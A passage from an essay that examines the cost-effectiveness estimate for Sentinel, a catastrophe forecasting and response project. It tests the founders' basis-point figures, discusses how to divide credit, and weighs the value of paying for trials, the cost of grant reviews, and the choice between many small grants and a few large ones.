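| Linch's answer to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum | $100 million to $1 billion |
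| The most that humanity could plausibly spend | About $3 billion |

NunoSempere divided the total cost of AI safety research by the existential risk it may have averted. For example, 2,000 people working for five years at $100,000 a year cost $1 billion. If they have lowered existential risk by half a percentage point, or 50 basis points, each basis point cost $20 million. Linch's figure came from a gut feeling about the available grants. The last row is for an imagined project that employs tens of millions of people for decades. That row is useful mainly for rejecting hopeless proposals early.

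By these figures, Sentinel is at least seven times as cost-effective as typical AI safety research, and perhaps 190 times. Part of the gap comes from Sempere's scepticism about technical AI research. SoGive's editors suspected that he had overestimated the size of the field and underestimated how much risk it had averted. Changing either assumption would make the research look more cost-effective. Even so, a gap this large is a reason to check the estimate for Sentinel carefully.

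### Testing the estimate

Sentinel can avert a catastrophe only if several things happen in turn. A threat has to develop slowly enough to be visible in advance, Sentinel has to notice it before others do, and somebody has to act on the warning in a way that changes the outcome. The founders publish an interactive model and invite readers to enter their own probabilities. A simple version, with invented percentages that reproduce the central estimate, looks like this:

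1,000 basis points × 50% visible in advance × 20% noticed first by Sentinel × 3.5% then averted = 3.5 basis points

Forecasters have some basis for estimating how often large disasters happen. Samotsvety (2024) gave a 23% chance that war would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years, and a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would. But disasters on that scale are far more likely than existential ones. A model that started from these forecasts would also need a guess at the chance that such a disaster goes on to threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential.

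The last step matters most because Sentinel had not funded its response work when the founders made the estimate. If a response averts 0.1% of the catastrophes that Sentinel notices first, instead of 3.5%, the total falls to 0.1 basis points. The founders' figures imply a cost of about $1.5 million, so each basis point would cost $15 million. That is below the threshold in their appeal but almost three times Sempere's stricter threshold.

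The little evidence about this step is discouraging. In *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, Nuño Sempere recalls that he and fellow forecaster Misha Yagudin foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. They made about $19,000 on prediction markets, but couldn't help enough people leave or affect what happened. That disappointment was one of his reasons for starting Sentinel. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, Sentinel had warnings a week before and again the day before. Part of the response team met and learned how to gather faster next time, but took no action.

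Both times the forecasters were early, but their forecasts had little effect. Two cases are weak evidence, and nobody could have expected a small team to stop either attack. But the estimate assumes that Sentinel can sometimes change the course of far larger events.

Saul Munn, who supported Sentinel's 2024 appeal on Manifund, listed the questions most likely to change his mind about it. He ranked whether Sentinel could prevent or soften a catastrophe it had forecast above whether it could forecast one. Sempere sees the same difficulty with ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a disaster ruins harvests. He thinks its impact is hard to model because, in a crisis, somebody has to listen to the group and somebody else has to carry out its ideas.

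The estimate also looks high compared with the risk in a single year. Most items in Sentinel's full budget are priced by the year, so the money would pay for roughly one year of work. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over a century, each year carries about 10 basis points. To avert 3.5 of them, Sentinel would have to remove about a third of all existential risk in that year. Even if the whole 10% falls within the next twenty years, it would have to remove 7% of that year's risk. The estimate is easier to defend if one year's money builds something that stays useful for much longer, such as software or a trained team, but that would need continued funding.

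In their 2024 appeal, the founders warned that people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. Sentinel would still meet the $20 million threshold if the central estimate were 47 times too high, and the $5.4 million threshold if it were about 12 times too high. These margins are smaller than they seem because errors multiply. Being too optimistic by a factor of two about each of four inputs makes the result 16 times too high.

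Few people seem to have checked the figures closely. The only comment on them under the 2025 appeal came almost four weeks later. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether "10 M" should be "1 M", and Sempere thanked him.

The founders call the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out some benefits, including the everyday usefulness of the brief and whatever other groups learn from Sentinel's experience. But these benefits would have to be very large to make up for a response that doesn't work.

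Sempere himself is lukewarm about this kind of calculation. In his advice to SoGive, he marked direct estimates of existential risk reduction as a "maybe" and preferred thresholds and estimates of intermediate results. For Sentinel, one such result would be how much earlier its warnings come than official ones, which a donor could check without estimating humanity's chances of surviving the century.

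### Why $50,000 doesn't buy a proportional share

Scaling the founders' range down to $50,000 gives a reduction of 0.01 to 0.36 basis points in the chance of an existential catastrophe. On paper, this is easily enough, because at $20 million per basis point, a $50,000 grant needs a reduction of only 0.0025 basis points, or one in four million.

But this assumes that every dollar does the same amount of good, which is unlikely for Sentinel's response plan because its parts depend on one another. Suppose nine tenths of Sentinel's estimated benefit, or 3.15 basis points, depends on funding the whole $425,000 plan. Then a $50,000 grant for response achieves nothing if the other $375,000 never arrives, but 3.15 basis points if it completes the funding. Crediting the grant with a proportional share of that benefit amounts to assuming a 12% chance that it will complete the funding.

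The donor can improve on those odds by making the $50,000 conditional on others pledging the remaining $375,000 by a certain date. This works only if some of the others don't set the same condition, or if someone collects all the pledges at once.

Proportional scaling is more reasonable for detection, because forecasters' hours are easy to divide. But the value of those hours in a crisis still depends on someone else responding.

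That creates a double-counting problem. If a donor, Sentinel and a health ministry are all indispensable to stopping an outbreak, each can truthfully say that the effort would have failed without its contribution. If all three claim full credit, the total is three times the actual benefit. Game theorists avoid this with the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. Here, each gets a third of the credit.

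NunoSempere considers exact Shapley values impossible to calculate for existential risk, but suggests dividing a project's credit by the number of people or steps it depends on. If three parties are indispensable, the optimistic estimate of 0.36 basis points for a $50,000 grant falls to 0.12.

Nobody can reliably distinguish a one-in-four-million improvement from one ten times smaller. A randomised trial can't measure the difference, since no one can rerun the world with and without the grant. A donor can judge much better whether a small trial would give a larger funder useful information.

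### Paying for a trial

Staged funding can make a grant worthwhile even if the trial itself prevents nothing. Call the grant *G* and the cost of reviewing it *C*. The trial succeeds with probability *p*, and a larger funder then acts on the result with probability *q*. *V* is the net value of that later funding, meaning the good it does beyond what the larger funder could have done with the money elsewhere. If the larger funder wouldn't have paid without the trial, the grant is worth making for its information alone when:

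*p* × *q* × *V* > *G* + *C*

A $20,000 trial with a $2,000 review and a 10% chance of success is worth funding only if *V* is more than $220,000, assuming a larger funder is certain to follow up. If the chance of follow-up is only 20%, *V* has to be more than $1.1 million.

These figures are easier to judge against the cost of a real team. If the larger funder would spend $425,000 on a response team, the team must do about 1.5 times as much good as the funder's next-best option to have a net value of $220,000, and about 3.6 times as much to have a net value of $1.1 million. The second requirement is demanding but possible, and much easier to think about than one four-millionth of an existential catastrophe.

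Whether the trial is worth paying for still depends on the choice of threshold. Suppose a successful team would avert 0.1 basis points. At $20 million per basis point, that is worth $2 million, or $1.575 million after subtracting the team's cost, so the trial is worth paying for even with a 20% chance of follow-up. At $5.4 million per basis point, the benefit is worth $540,000, or $115,000 after subtracting the team's cost, so the trial isn't worth paying for even if follow-up is certain.

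A trial also has to tell good teams from bad ones. Suppose one response team in ten is good, and funding it would be worth a net $3 million, while funding any of the others would waste $425,000. Without more information, a funder who picks a team loses $82,500 on average and should refuse. If 80% of good teams and 20% of bad ones would pass a drill, 26% of all teams would pass. Almost a third of those would be good, so funding a team that passes is worth about $629,000 on average. If a team that passes has a 20% chance of being funded, the drill is worth $32,700, which is more than its $22,000 cost.

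If good and bad teams are equally likely to pass, the drill is worth nothing, however smoothly it goes. The donor and the team should therefore agree beforehand on what would count as a failure. For example, the team might pass only if seven of its nine members reply within twelve hours and an outside judge finds the resulting plan feasible. Sentinel learned something about gathering its team from the meeting during Iran's attack, but there was no published standard that the team could have failed.

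Some useful tests cost almost nothing. When Nuño Sempere took over the idea from ALERT, its organisers asked the people on their list of possible reservists to sign up again through a new form. According to Sempere, the project lost a large majority of them. Some may have had doubts about the new version or missed the message. Even so, the result suggests, without the expense of a drill, that a list of willing names can greatly overstate how many people will turn up.

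Direct benefits and possible harm can be added to the formula. If *B* is the good that the trial does by itself and *H* is the harm to expect from it, the condition becomes:

(*p* × *q* × *V*) + *B* − *H* > *G* + *C*

For instance, a 1% chance of a false alarm that does $1 million of damage adds $10,000 to the cost. In the first example, with no direct benefit and a 20% chance of follow-up, *V* must then exceed $1.6 million instead of $1.1 million. A drill that stays inside the team has almost none of this risk, while a trial that sends warnings to the public could have much more. *V* should also include any harm the larger team might do later. Kulveit's objection to Sentinel's response team would enter the calculation here.

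The chance of follow-up funding, *q*, may be the hardest input to defend for emergency response. Sentinel's first $10,000 led to much more money, but donors spent most of it on forecasting. Several large funders had already turned ALERT down. Before paying for a trial, a donor could reduce this uncertainty by asking a larger funder what result would persuade it to support a response team. If the funder says no drill would, *q* is close to zero, and the donor should pay for the trial only if its direct benefits are worth the money.

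### The cost of reviewing and applying

A careful review is expensive relative to a small grant. A $10,000 review adds 50% to the cost of a $20,000 grant but only 1% to the cost of a $1 million one. Suppose 40% of projects are worthless and the review identifies all of them. It would save an average of $8,000 on the small grant, which is less than the review costs, and $400,000 on the large one. On these assumptions, the review saves more than it costs only on grants above $25,000.

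A review is worth more if the project could do damage. If a $20,000 grant has a 3% chance of causing $1 million of harm, a review that would catch the problem is worth an extra $30,000, so spending $10,000 on it can be sensible.

Review costs vary widely between funders. NunoSempere says the Long-Term Future Fund tended to spend around an hour on each grant, which would cost about $100 if staff time costs $100 an hour. Coefficient Giving had 70 staff and 226 listed grants in 2025, or about 16 weeks of staff time per grant. If each employee costs $150,000 a year, that is about $46,000 per grant, close to the $50,000 limit for a small grant. This overstates the cost of review, because staff also design programmes, look for grantees and advise them afterwards.

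More review might also produce better choices. Sempere thought SoGive should be able to find better grants than the Long-Term Future Fund because it could spend much longer on each one. That is plausible, but he did not compare their results.

The cost of a grant also includes the time spent on applications that fail. ACX Grants received about 16 applications for every one it funded in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten. At that ratio, the $2,000 in the example pays for about an hour and a quarter per application at $100 an hour. Spending five hours on each would cost $7,800 per grant. A donor who meets one promising team through a friend avoids most of this expense but loses the chance to compare that team with others.

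One donor's review can save other donors work. Munn spent between 5 and 20 hours thinking about Sentinel and discussing it with Rai Sur before he published his opinion. At $100 an hour, that time is worth $500 to $2,000, and other donors could read the result for free. But it helps them only if they examine his reasoning instead of copying his conclusion.

The net grant is the award minus the value of the time the recipient spends applying and reporting. If a team spends 20 hours applying for a $20,000 grant and another 20 on reports, and values its time at $50 an hour, the net grant is $18,000, a loss of 10%. For a $1 million grant with the same paperwork, the loss is 0.2%.

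A grant's net value looks much lower once you count the time unsuccessful applicants spend applying. An ACX applicant had about a 6% chance of receiving an average of roughly $42,000, so the expected value of an application was about $2,700. If applicants' time is worth $50 an hour, a 54-hour application would cancel out that value. If each application took ten hours, the applicants' combined time would be worth about 19% of the money awarded. A short form is therefore especially valuable when many people compete for small grants.

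Fundraising can also take up the time of the person a project most needs. McKenzie spent the equivalent of eleven weeks on funders and paperwork while VaccinateCA was running. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, that time is worth $44,000, or less than 4% of the $1.2 million he raised. The same effort would equal 88% of a $50,000 grant, without counting what he could have done for the vaccine rollout in those weeks.

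### Many small grants or a few large ones

How to divide a budget depends on how quickly returns fall as a project gets more money. Suppose four times as much money produces only twice as much good. Then twenty grants of $50,000 achieve about 4.5 times as much as one grant of $1 million, if all the recipients are equally able. NunoSempere thinks returns at the Long-Term Future Fund fell fairly steeply as it spent more.

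The result reverses if a response team needs a minimum amount of money to achieve anything. If that minimum is $425,000, spending $1 million on twenty grants of $50,000 produces no working teams, while spending it on two grants of $500,000 produces two. Review costs also favor larger grants. At $10,000 each, twenty reviews use up a fifth of the $1 million.

Science funders face a similar choice, but their experience doesn't transfer easily to emergency response. A scientist with a salary and a laboratory can often use $50,000 to run one more experiment, and Fast Grants funded only people in roughly that position. A new response team is likely to lack both staff and premises. Myers and Tham's survey of academics can't show which grant size produces more, because it covered intentions, not results.

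Spreading money widely also requires enough good recipients, and emergency response has very few. Making twenty grants would mean supporting people who haven't shown much interest in the work.

Small trials followed by one large grant avoid part of this problem. In the earlier example, a drill has a 26% chance of producing a team that passes. The chance that at least one team passes is 45% with two teams and 59% with three. If a larger funder would support only one team, and there is a 20% chance that it does so, one trial yields about $10,700 more than it costs, two yield $12,900 more, and three yield $8,800 more. On these invented figures, a donor should therefore test two teams.
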